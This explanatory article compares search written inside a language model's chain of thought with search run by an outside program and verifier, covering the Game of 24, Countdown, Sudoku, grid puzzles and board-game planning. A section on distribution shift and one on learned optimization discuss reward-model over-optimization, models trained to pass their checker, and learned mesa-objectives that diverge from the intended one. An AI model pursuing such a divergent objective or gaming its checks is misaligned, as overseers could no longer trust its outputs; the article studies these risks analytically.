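# Search inside a language model's chain of thought and search run from outside with a verifier

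## Two ways for a language model to search

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. On an easy question, the first answer is often correct. Harder problems, such as a competition proof or a bug in a large program, usually take several attempts and a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Computer scientists call this process search. It is among the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence. In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as movement through a tree of partial solutions.

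Language models can search in two ways. In learned in-context search, the model searches within one chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. It proposes an idea, checks it, drops it and tries another, as it learned to do in training. In scaffolded search, a separate program calls the model to generate candidates and picks among them. The two can look alike to a user because both use extra computation and return a single answer.

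### The parts of a search

Any search needs candidates, which may be whole answers or only first steps. It also needs a record of the attempts so far, a way to evaluate them, and a rule for when to go deeper, go back, or stop. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) use more specific terms in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. A state is a partial solution, and expanding a state means generating the states one step beyond it. The frontier is the set of states generated but not yet explored. Pruning discards a state, backtracking returns to an earlier one, and a goal check tests whether the current state solves the problem. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal.

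| Part | Learned in-context search | Scaffolded search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The model writes them into its chain of thought | The program requests them from the generator, the model that proposes steps or answers |
| Record | The text so far | The search log, the program's own list of candidates, scores and discarded branches |
| Evaluation | The model's written checks, plus preferences that never reach the page | A verifier, meaning whatever scores or accepts candidates from outside the generator |
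| Next move | Whatever the model writes next | A rule in the program's code |

The evaluation row needs a qualification, because a model can write out its search and still leave part of the evaluation implicit. Gandhi and colleagues designed a format for writing out a search in full. The text includes the current state, the goal, the goal checks and the moves between branches, but the heuristic, the values of states and the pruning strategy stay implicit. A reader can therefore see which branches the model explored without necessarily learning why it chose them.

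### One puzzle, solved three ways

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must write an expression that equals 24 and uses each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, for which one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

A model that searches in its chain of thought might begin with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. It tries 13 + 13 − 10 and gets 16, tries adding all three and gets 36, and writes that this start looks hopeless. It is right, because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. The model backtracks to the original numbers and takes 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10. It tries 4 × 4 + 10 and gets 26, so it goes back one step, computes 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24, confirms that each number appears once, and answers. The failed attempts stay in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. But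 nothing forces it to backtrack. If it had kept trying combinations of 10, 13 and 13 until its token budget ran out, it would have made a wrong commitment, which is an early mistaken step that the rest of the chain builds on.

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N complete answers independently and returns the one the verifier rates highest, so it needs no backtracking. With N = 3, one chain might start from 4 + 9 and end at 16, another might compute 13 − 9, then 4 × 4, and end at 26, and a third might find the solution. The verifier, a few lines of code that compute the expression and count the numbers, picks the third. The chain that ended at 26 made a good first step, but the program discards the whole chain, and no other chain continues from that step. Success depends on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, and on the verifier recognizing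 that answer.

In a tree search, the program prompts the generator for one step at a time. Suppose the generator proposes four openings: 4 + 9, 13 − 9, 10 − 4 and 9 × 13. The verifier scores the numbers that remain after each. The last leaves 4, 10 and 117, and 117 is too big to be promising. If the program keeps the two best states, 13 − 9 (leaving 4, 4 and 10) and 10 − 4 (leaving 6, 9 and 13), they form its frontier, and it expands both. One path from each leads to 4 and 6, which the verifier rates highly, and one more step finishes the puzzle.

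Yao and colleagues tested this last method on the Game of 24 in May 2023 with GPT-4, so their results are dated. The same model proposed the steps and, under a separate prompt, rated each resulting state as sure, maybe or impossible to reach 24. The program kept five states per step. It solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, or 45% when it kept only one state. A single chain of thought solved 4%. When they sampled 100 chains per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was right, the figure rose to 49%. A real best-of-100 system would have matched that, because a program can check each answer by arithmetic. Taking the most common answer among 100 chains solved 9%. Scoring first steps helped so much because about 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first step.

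Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. This is simple and takes little compute, but it cannot return to a state it has dropped, so one bad score early on can lose the solution for good. In each round, Monte Carlo tree search walks down the tree, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely visited. It then adds a new state, estimates that state's value (often by playing the problem out to the end from there), and updates the scores along the path it took. Unlike beam search, it can return to a branch that scored poorly early on.

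Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, interpret the Game of 24 result as a nearly fourfold gain in efficiency at the same accuracy. They note that independent sampling can, in theory, reach whatever tree search reaches if it draws enough samples. Tree search can also be expensive. They ran Monte Carlo tree search on one mathematics problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and valued each state by sampling 128 completions and counting the correct ones. A single tree used up to 20 million tokens, or about $100.

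### Verifiers, from proof checkers to self-judgement

The puzzle had an exact verifier. Most problems don't, and the substitutes differ in what they let through.

A proof checker is the most reliable kind of verifier. It tests every inference in a formal proof against the rules of a logic. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't capture what the mathematician meant. Unit tests are the next most reliable. They run a candidate program on selected inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program that passes these tests but fails on other inputs is a false positive, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

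Below these stand learned reward models, neural networks that predict whether an answer is right. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, and a process reward model scores each step of an unfinished one, which is what a tree search needs. The training labels can come from people who mark individual steps, or from the model itself. In the second method the trainer completes a partial solution S many times and takes the share of completions that end correctly:

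v(S) = (1/K) × (number of the K completions from S that reach the right answer)

Xiang and colleagues trained process reward models this way on up to 7,086 mathematics questions, with 16 completions per step and the small Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. More data made the predictions more accurate. But when these models chose answers in best-of-N sampling, they still did much worse than an oracle that always picks correctly.

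A model that judges its own work ranks last, because whatever misled it in solving the problem may mislead it again in checking. Xiang and colleagues show a chain of thought in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Mode, an early reasoning model, makes a faulty check and starts over. This placement is the least certain in the ranking, since a strong model's self-criticism may well beat a weak reward model. Rough judgements can also be good enough when they only steer the search. Yao and colleagues used rough ratings from GPT-4 this way and checked the final answer with arithmetic.

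More reliable verifiers apply to fewer kinds of problems. Formal proof tools work mainly in mathematics, as Xiang and colleagues point out, and comparing final answers with a key doesn't work for proofs and scientific derivations, where the argument is what matters. A learned judge can score almost anything but is less reliable.

### How a model learns to search in its own text

Ordinary text is poor training data for search because a written solution usually leaves out the search that produced it. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates about one point of a finite set until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced theory,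 but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that don't work on this problem. The published solution starts by choosing a line that splits the points into roughly equal halves, and the reason for that choice becomes clear only at the end, so the writer must have known the whole argument before writing the first sentence.

Xiang and colleagues therefore describe the making of a hard solution as

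question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, answer)

where s₁ to s_n are the steps on the printed page and z₁ to z_K are the explorations that the page leaves out. Their name for the sequence of z's is Meta Chain-of-Thought, and their proposal is to train models to produce it. As evidence that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, already did so, they cite results on a set of competition problems. On the easiest ones o1 wrote about as much as human solvers do. On harder ones it wrote far more, and its lead over other models generally widened. That fits the theory, though a model that merely spelled out longer calculations would show much the same pattern.

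Researchers can supply the missing explorations by training a language model to imitate a conventional search program. They run the program on many problems, record every move, including dead ends, and train the model to predict the resulting text. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) includes such a trace for Countdown, a game similar to the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. The numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15, and the target is 26. The program lists 84/14 = 6 and 84/2 = 42 as two possible first moves. It follows the first, tries 2 × 6 and 15 + 6 from there, then switches to the second.

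Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters on 500,000 Countdown traces, only about 57% of which ended in a solution. It solved 51% of new problems, while an identical model trained only on optimal solutions solved 26%. Xiang and colleagues report a similar effect from work by Ye and colleagues on a model with 124 million parameters. Its accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94% when half the training steps contained an error followed by a marker and a correction.

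The other way is reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model writes many chains of thought for a problem with a known answer, a checker tests each final answer, and training makes the successful chains more likely. If pausing to check or starting again raises the success rate, the model will do it more often, so nobody has to write out a search. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gehring and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 70B revised programs after feedback from public tests. Its success rate on held-out problems was 27.5% before training, 27.2% after supervised imitation and 40.1% after reinforcement learning with hidden tests as the reward.

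A model that searches alone in its chain of thought has usually been trained with a verifier, which is no longer used after training. A scaffold that runs the search from outside the model still uses a verifier on every problem.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for using this verifier. Let H be the number of tokens the model may spend on a problem and n the number of training samples. In the worst case, imitation without a reward signal falls short of the best comparable policy by at least on the order of H/√n. For a simple reinforcement-learning method, the shortfall is at most on the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from imitation grows like √H, while the shortfall from reinforcement learning stays bounded.

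The theorem assumes that the base model's correct solutions vary a good deal in length and that the model has a fair chance of producing solutions somewhat better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that the models they examined met both conditions, and their experiments on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters agree with the theory. But their "verifier-based" group includes both reinforcement learning and outside search, and they explicitly leave the difference between the two aside. The result therefore supports using a verifier but gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the other.

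### The dispute over o1

When OpenAI launched o1, it disclosed little about how the model worked, and many outsiders suspected a hidden scaffold. A graph in the launch material showed accuracy rising with the computation used per question. An obvious way for an outside search to use more computation is to explore more branches.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed that o1 ran a shallow search with a verifier scoring each step. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued against that guess. He pointed out that one can produce the same graph without a setting that controls how long the model runs, by sampling a model many times on each question, grouping the answers by length, and plotting each group's accuracy. He also noted that when his own team ran reinforcement learning on checked answers for longer than was useful, their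 model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" over and over. He concluded that o1 was one model writing one long chain, and that all the search came from reinforcement learning.

Xiang and colleagues partly agreed. They saw backtracking and repetition in o1's published reasoning and suspected that its training data had included examples of search, though Lambert doubted this. They did not claim that o1 ran a tree search while answering.

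Both sides inferred all this from outside OpenAI. Lambert's reading has some support because the same behaviour appeared in other models. Setlur and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 among the models trained by reinforcement learning on final outcomes, and Xiang and colleagues found backtracking and self-checks in R1's chains too. A model can evidently reason this way without an outside search, but this doesn't show what OpenAI built.

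### Three kinds of distribution shift

Both kinds of search depend on trained components, which can fail under distribution shift, that is, when their inputs differ from those they were trained on. Three such differences matter here, and they affect the two kinds of search unequally.

A model may face a problem unlike those it was trained on. Gandhi and colleagues tested a mild case by withholding a tenth of the Countdown targets from training, and the model trained on search traces kept its advantage on them. New problems can differ far more from the training data than these did. Xiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues showing that a policy from standard reinforcement learning can do arbitrarily worse on new tasks than an ideal one, though we can infer little about typical cases from a worst-case theorem. A scaffold's generator has to handle the same unfamiliar problem,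 but its verifier may be unaffected. An arithmetic check or a proof checker works as before because it wasn't trained on data, while a learned reward model can fail along with the generator.

A problem of a familiar type can also need a longer search than any in training. In Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers so that the traces would fit into a window of 4,096 tokens; with five numbers, a trace can run to 60,000. A model trained only on short searches would have to track many more branches than it did in training. A scaffold's loop, by contrast, runs the same way for the thousandth candidate as for the tenth.

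The search itself causes the remaining shift. Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus an error that is positive as often as negative. Across ordinary answers, the errors roughly cancel. But if a program picks the highest-scoring answer out of a thousand, an upward error probably accounts for part of that score, and the answer may well be of an unusual kind that the reward model never saw in training. The more strongly the program selects for score, the worse this gets, until true quality stops rising or even falls. This is called over-optimization.

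Learned in-context search has a related problem. Xiang and colleagues discuss a 2024 result from Kumar and colleagues, who trained a model to correct mistakes from a fixed collection. The model got steadily better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model has to practise on its own output, which means reinforcement learning. But that training favours whatever the checker accepts, so the checker then evaluates answers from a model trained to pass its checks.

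### Written criteria and learned ones

In a scaffold, a programmer writes the code that selects the winning candidate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens when search arises inside a trained network instead. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The training process is one optimizer, and its objective is called the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which no programmer chose.

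They also offered a toy model of why training might produce such a network. Training has a fixed amount P of optimization to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. Building a network that can do x units of search when it runs costs f(x). Whatever is left over gets spread across the situations, so each one receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second doesn't, so a varied environment favours networks that do their own search. The model assumes that no two situations share anything useful, which is too strong. Hubinger and colleagues call many of its assumptions questionable.

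Their example of how the two objectives can differ is a set of training mazes in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behavior in those mazes would be the same either way. A maze with blue doors and red furniture would reveal the difference. Reinforcement learning on checked answers leaves the same ambiguity. The checker rewards final answers that match a key, and the model learns some criteria for which steps are promising and when an answer is good enough to stop. Several sets of criteria could have earned the same reward on the training problems, and at run time the model uses the one it learned.

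It's unclear whether today's reasoning models meet Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition of an optimizer. The definition depends on internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish. A chain of thought is an output of the network, and even when it looks like search, listing candidates and rejecting them, it does not show whether the network contains an explicit objective. The 2019 argument was theoretical and aimed at more advanced systems than existed then.

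Hubinger and colleagues discussed building the search in by hand as a partial remedy. This reduces the network's need to develop its own search and lets the designers specify the objective or train it directly. They warned that a learned model of the objective remains underdetermined outside its training distribution. If a scaffold uses a proof checker, a person can therefore read the whole criterion. If it uses a reward model, the rule of taking the highest score is readable, but the function that computes the score was learned rather than written by a person. If the generator is itself a reasoning model, a learned search has already chosen each candidate before it reaches the verifier.

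## CountDown and Sudoku: the two methods at equal compute

Gandhi and colleagues found that a model solved about twice as many Countdown problems after training on search traces as after training on optimal solutions. But they gave each model one attempt per problem, and a search trace can be thousands of tokens long, while an optimal solution takes a few lines. The model trained on optimal solutions could have made many attempts with the compute used for one long trace.

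In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two games and compared one long search trace with many short answers at the same total compute. The short answers did better on CountDown, and the long trace did better on Sudoku.

### Two search trees

This version of CountDown starts with four numbers, like the Game of 24. These make six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. Each move replaces two numbers with one, which leaves 12 options for the second move and 4 for the third. The whole tree has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, each only three moves long. A fifth number would raise the count to 46,080.

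A Sudoku player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, each column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Qin and colleagues used hard puzzles with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, so a path to the solution has 50 or 60 steps. Many of those steps follow logically from earlier ones, and the solver needs to search only when it can't deduce the next step and has to guess.

One of their examples shows how long a wrong guess can stay in place. The solver puts a 3 in a cell of the top row where a 9 belongs. It guesses another cell, fills in more than 30 others, and only then finds a cell that no digit fits. It tries the other candidate for the second guess and reaches another dead end. Then it goes back to the 3, replaces it with a 9, and finishes the puzzle without guessing again.

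### One model that searches and one that answers

The training data for both models came from depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. For CountDown, a program ran this search on 500,000 problems, dropping any state whose remaining numbers had a sum too far from the target. This rule sometimes discarded the right path, and the program solved only 57% of the problems. Qin and colleagues wrote out every search as text, including those that failed, and trained a "backtracking model" on the result. They trained a "direct model" on only the solutions to the 285,000 solved problems, without the dead ends.

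To make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22, for instance, the search trace begins with 96 − 78 = 18. It reaches the wrong totals 7, 29, 15 and 29 before arriving at 22 / 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. The direct model's training text for the same problem contains only the three correct operations.

For Sudoku, the program combined depth-first search with seven techniques that human players use, and it solved 98% of three million puzzles. The training set had 2.8 million puzzles.

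The CountDown models had 17 million parameters and a vocabulary of 74 tokens, and the Sudoku models had 38 million parameters and a vocabulary of 110 tokens. Both were much smaller than ordinary language models, which have billions of parameters, and each was trained only on its own puzzle.

Qin and colleagues tested the models on 200 new problems per game. The backtracking model did learned in-context search, writing a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many independent answers, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. This is best-of-N sampling with a perfect verifier, so the score equals coverage.

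### The price of a long trace

Equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computation. These models are transformers, which compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so later tokens cost more. Qin and colleagues estimated the cost of N sequences of T tokens as

cost = N × L × (c × T + d × T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model, and c is the fixed work per token in each layer. The first term inside the parentheses grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the second grows roughly with its square.

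With the dimensions of the 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 1.4 times as much compute as eight answers of 512 tokens. The two terms are equal at about 8,700 tokens. At 60,000 tokens, the length Gandhi and colleagues gave for some five-number traces, the second term is about seven times the first. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) lists this growth in compute as a limitation of training models on search traces. At the same length, the second term is a smaller share of the compute in wider models, because c grows faster than d with width.

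This formula also leaves out waiting time. A model has to write a single trace in order, but it can generate many separate answers at once. Scaffolded search involves the same trade-off between computation and waiting time. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) contrasts Monte Carlo tree search, which uses earlier results to choose its next path but runs slowly, with beam search, which wastes some computation but finishes sooner.

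### Opposite winners

On CountDown, the direct model's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time its computation doubled. The backtracking model gained less and less from longer traces and solved 102 of the 200 problems at its full budget. Qin and colleagues suggest that it lost track of the states it had visited, and that the rising computation per token reduced its gains further. On Sudoku, the backtracking model stayed ahead, though its lead shrank at larger budgets.

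With 200 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance. The order of the two models is better supported because, within each game, it was the same at all four model sizes, from 3 to 144 million parameters.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to the depth of the trees. A direct answer has to get the whole path right on the first try. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, a path of d steps succeeds with probability p^d. Three steps at 80% give 51%, while fifty-five steps give 6% at 95% and 0.3% at 90%. Real steps aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows why a model that can repair an early mistake has more to gain on a long path.

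They tested this by changing the depth of each game. In "stacked" CountDown, the player gets eight numbers, must use the first four to make the fifth, and then combines the last four to reach the target. This lengthens the solution path without widening the search as much as eight free numbers would. The direct model's lead shrank considerably, and at some budgets it fell behind. For Sudoku, they filled in ten more cells per puzzle, and the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead shrank. The result at 17 million parameters was unclear.

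Depth is probably only part of the explanation, because the training traces also differed in quality. The search that produced the CountDown traces solved 57% of its problems, while the one for Sudoku solved nearly all. Larger backtracking models did better on Sudoku but not on CountDown, where they were already close to the limit set by their traces. Training on traces from a better CountDown search might therefore have narrowed the gap without any change in depth.

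### A verifier that cost nothing

The direct model's win on CountDown depends on scoring that treats the verifier as perfect and doesn't count its compute. Qin and colleagues could reasonably score it this way because checking an answer takes only a few additions and multiplications. They say their analysis applies to tasks where outside checking is easy, and they leave other tasks to future work.

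Majority voting, which returns the most common of the sampled answers and needs no verifier, was about as accurate as a single answer, however many answers the model sampled. Part of the reason is that a CountDown problem often has several correct solutions, so the votes split among them. Majority voting works better on mathematics problems where different arguments lead to the same final number. Still, almost all of the direct model's gain from extra samples came from an external verifier picking the right one.

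The backtracking model didn't need that help to stop, because its trace compares each total with the target and ends when they match. If checking took a lot of compute, the N checks would add substantially to the direct model's compute, and if checking were unreliable, the model might choose a false positive. Either could change the CountDown result.

The models also limit what we can learn from this experiment. A model with 17 million parameters that was trained on only one game has no general knowledge to help it recognize a promising move, and it learned to backtrack by copying a program rather than by finding out when backtracking helps. Today's reasoning models differ in both respects.

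### Copied habits and needless words

That copying is the first of two causes Qin and colleagues give for the backtracking model's poor performance on CountDown. To test it, they counted how many wrong final numbers the search program and the backtracking model each reached before the right one. For the direct model, they counted the samples it needed. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, and the two solved mostly the same problems within a given number of mistakes. The direct model solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts, and the set it solved was quite different.

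Qin and colleagues conclude that the direct model discovered a more efficient way to search. However, it doesn't search within a single answer, and it may only have learned which moves tend to work. Either way, it avoided dead ends that the backtracking model had learned to visit.

If the original model trailed because it had learned bad search habits, training on a wider range of strategies should help. Another model, trained on traces from 32 strategies, some depth-first and some breadth-first (which examines all the moves at one level before going deeper), did better than the original and came close to the accuracy of the searches it imitated, but it still trailed the direct model. None of the search programs tested found solutions both reliably and briefly, so none was an obviously better source of training traces.

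The second cause is verbosity. A model that has to write down every step gets little practice at reasoning silently. Qin and colleagues guessed that their model could look one step ahead without writing it down, so they trained a version on traces that skipped the last step of each search path. That version solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model.

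This supports their idea but doesn't prove it. With shorter traces, each branch takes less compute and more branches fit within 4,096 tokens, so the gain might come from extra search as well as from silent reasoning. They describe the problems the new model solved as a superset of those the original model solved, but by their own counts it missed 19 of the original model's 102.

### What reinforcement learning changed

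Qin and colleagues then trained both CountDown models further with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning on checked answers. They used the same training problems, so any improvement came from further attempts and feedback.

Reinforcement learning improved the backtracking model at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, the model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program that wrote its training traces. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like the program's. Once it no longer had to predict the next token of the program's search, it learned better ways to search. Its accuracy was then about equal to that of the direct model before reinforcement learning.

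GRPO changed the direct model differently. Its first answer was now correct on 82 of the 200 problems, more than any hand-written strategy solved at so small a budget. But before GRPO, it could already solve all 82 within 64 samples. Its later samples now added little, and at large budgets it did worse than before.

A simplified case shows how both can happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. One attempt per problem solves one of them on average, and 64 attempts per problem nearly always solve all ten. Suppose training then raises the chance to 100% on five problems and lowers it to zero on the others. One attempt per problem now solves five, and 64 attempts solve the same five. GRPO rewards each answer separately, so it doesn't encourage the model to keep a second approach for problems where the first fails.

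That loss of variety hurts performance on CountDown. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that some CountDown problems suit depth-first search and others breadth-first, and that there is no way to know beforehand which will work. If all the samples take the same approach, they will miss the problems suited to the other, however many samples are drawn.

### Better traces for the same kind of model

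Earlier work had suggested that a model could learn to solve problems that the searches it copied could not. Before further training, Gandhi and colleagues' small 2024 model did slightly worse on average than the search programs it had learned from. Its task was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. After further training on its own results, it solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 search strategies could solve. Gandhi and colleagues expected outside search to be more efficient in the short term, but thought learned search might do better later because it is more flexible.

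Moon and colleagues tried to give such a model better traces to learn from. With the first correct step of a Countdown problem as a hint, the model solved 73% of the training problems, and with the first two steps it solved 92%. But the model was unlikely to write such traces itself, because they went straight to the right branch, and training on unlikely text can damage a model's existing abilities. So Moon and colleagues put the hint inside a failed search. They found the last correct step in a failed trace, replaced one of the wrong moves after it with the right one, cut off the rest, and let the model continue from there. The resulting trace explored some bad branches before finding the good one.

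After reinforcement learning, this model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without the guided traces solved about 65%. The method needs a known solution for every training problem, which limits where it can be used.

Their revised version, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, adds a comparison of one sample with many. The comparison used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024. Each sample was a complete search trace, so the test combined the two kinds of search. Accuracy here means the share of problems with at least one correct trace.

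| Training on Countdown | 1 trace | 32 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Search traces only | 55.3% | 77.1% |
| Then on the model's own successful traces | 62.3% | 76.6% |
| Then on guided traces | 62.7% | 96.8% |

Training the model on its own successful traces improved its first-attempt score but not its 32-trace score. GRPO had much the same effect on Qin and colleagues' direct model. Training on the guided traces gave about the same first-attempt score but far more variety. A model can apparently learn paths from known solutions that it would rarely have found by itself, although here too the 32-trace score assumes a perfect verifier.

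### Does the whole history help?

A model that searches in its own text has a clear advantage over the usual scaffold because it can see everything it has tried. A failure on one branch could steer it away from similar branches elsewhere. In a typical tree search, the program prompts the model with one state at a time, without the rest of the search.

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, tested on three puzzles whether models use that advantage. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In the navigation puzzle, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid full of obstacles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and the experiments used two boxes instead of four to keep the searches short.

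The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for both methods. In one, the model wrote out a whole search as text, followed by the plan. In the other, an outside program ran best-first search, which always tries the untried move with the best score, and the model scored each move using only the current state, the move and the goal. Both versions were trained first on searches guided by a hand-written rule, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the puzzle in few moves.

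After reinforcement learning, the model that wrote its own search tried slightly fewer moves than the outside search, but it solved fewer puzzles in all three domains, even though it had access to the whole search history.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble telling where it was in the search tree. In one navigation trace, the agent goes up from row 7 to row 6 and then to row 5, where a wall blocks a move to the left. The next line records a move left that ends in row 6. That move must have started from the earlier position in row 6, but the trace doesn't include the return to it. Ordinary chains of thought have the same gap when a model writes that it will try a different approach without naming the point it is returning to.

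To fix this, they numbered every state and began each line with the number of the state that the move starts from. They call this number a parent pointer. They kept the underlying searches and the training procedure the same. The table gives the results after reinforcement learning, with the average number of moves tried in parentheses.

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
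| Outside best-first search | 99.8% (8.6) | 100% (17.0) | 99.1% (64.1) |
| Written search, no pointers | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| Written search, parent pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |
| Parent pointers, illegal moves blocked | – | – | 98.9% (54.7) |

The outside search had an advantage in Sokoban because a program worked out the result of every move, while in the written search the model had to track the player and the boxes. Blocking illegal moves removed most of the difference. That step needs the pointers, since a program can't check whether a move is legal without the position it starts from. It also makes the method a hybrid, in which the model chooses the branch and outside code blocks its illegal moves.

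Much of the gain in success seems to come from writing down the plan correctly after the search has found it. Without pointers, the model failed on 5.1% of the navigation puzzles, but in 94% of those failures its search had found a way to the goal and it wrote down the wrong plan. The search itself failed on only about 0.3% of puzzles. In Sokoban, the same calculation gives search failures on about 4% of puzzles without pointers and 6% with them, although Kang and colleagues used a looser test of success for traces without pointers. So the pointers may not have helped the model reach the goal more often in Sokoban, but they did help it get there in fewer moves and copy out the right path afterwards.

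Kang and colleagues also report that the written searches spread over more of the navigation grid than the outside search did, which would be consistent with the model avoiding cells it has already visited. The differences are small. The average distance between visited cells was 4.19 for written searches with pointers, 4.11 for those without, and 3.99 for the outside search.

These results rank the methods by moves tried, whereas Qin and colleagues compared them at equal computation. The outside search has to score many candidate moves for each one it makes, and the written search has to process a growing text, so either could use less compute on a given machine. Kang and colleagues also tested only one model, on three puzzles in which the player can see everything. Within those limits, their result gives some support to Qin and colleagues' suspicion that long traces fail partly because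 the model loses track of where it is in the search. Adding a few tokens to each line fixed much of that problem, and it also lets a human reader follow the search tree without having to reconstruct it.

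## Board games: planning in the text and planning by an outside tree search

Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on one-player puzzles, where a program can check whether the player has reached the goal. A chess player also has to allow for the opponent's replies and can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so a chess search relies on estimates of who is winning. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used one small language model to supply those estimates to both kinds of search. This was an early direct comparison of the two, and its results are now mainly of historical interest.

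### One model for the rules and the values

The multi-action-value model (MAV) plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it was trained from scratch on text records of games, so it can't hold a conversation.

Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the position that results. It then lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each, and names the move it would play. If the game is over, it gives the result instead. MAV can serve as a world model, used in place of the rules of the game, because it predicts how moves change the board. It also proposes moves and rates them, so it serves as both generator and verifier.

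The chess ratings came from Stockfish, a leading chess engine, which analysed each training position for 1 or 15 seconds. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Schultz and colleagues converted an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c)) − 1)

An advantage of one pawn gives a 59% chance of winning, and three pawns give 75%. This scale is divided into 64 ranges, and MAV is trained to predict a probability for each, so it can represent uncertainty about a move. In one position, it put a quiet rook move at 40–45% with little uncertainty. For a bishop sacrifice on the same board, which Stockfish rated the best move, it gave substantial probability to low, even and high chances of winning.

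MAV doesn't run an engine while it plays chess, but its judgement approximates an engine's search, which it learned from 3.1 billion chess positions. Few problems outside games have a comparable engine to learn from, and Schultz and colleagues list the need for one as a limitation.

### The outside search, step by step

The external search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the tree and calls MAV whenever it needs a new position.

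1. The program sends MAV the current position and gets back the legal moves and their values. It turns these into a prior probability P for each move. The five highest-rated moves share 95% of the probability according to their values, and the program spreads the other 5% evenly over all legal moves.
2. It walks down the tree from the current position. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

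   average value so far + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

   where N counts its earlier visits to all the moves from that position, n counts its visits to this move, and C is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that it has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.
3. On reaching a move that it hasn't explored, it sends MAV the position and the move. MAV returns the new position with its legal moves and their values, and the highest of these values becomes the estimate for the new position.
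4. The program adds that estimate to the running average of every move on the path, from the point of view of whichever player made the move.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one simulation. After 100 to 2,000 simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most often. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing system, used about 10,000 simulations per move and took the rules from a game engine.

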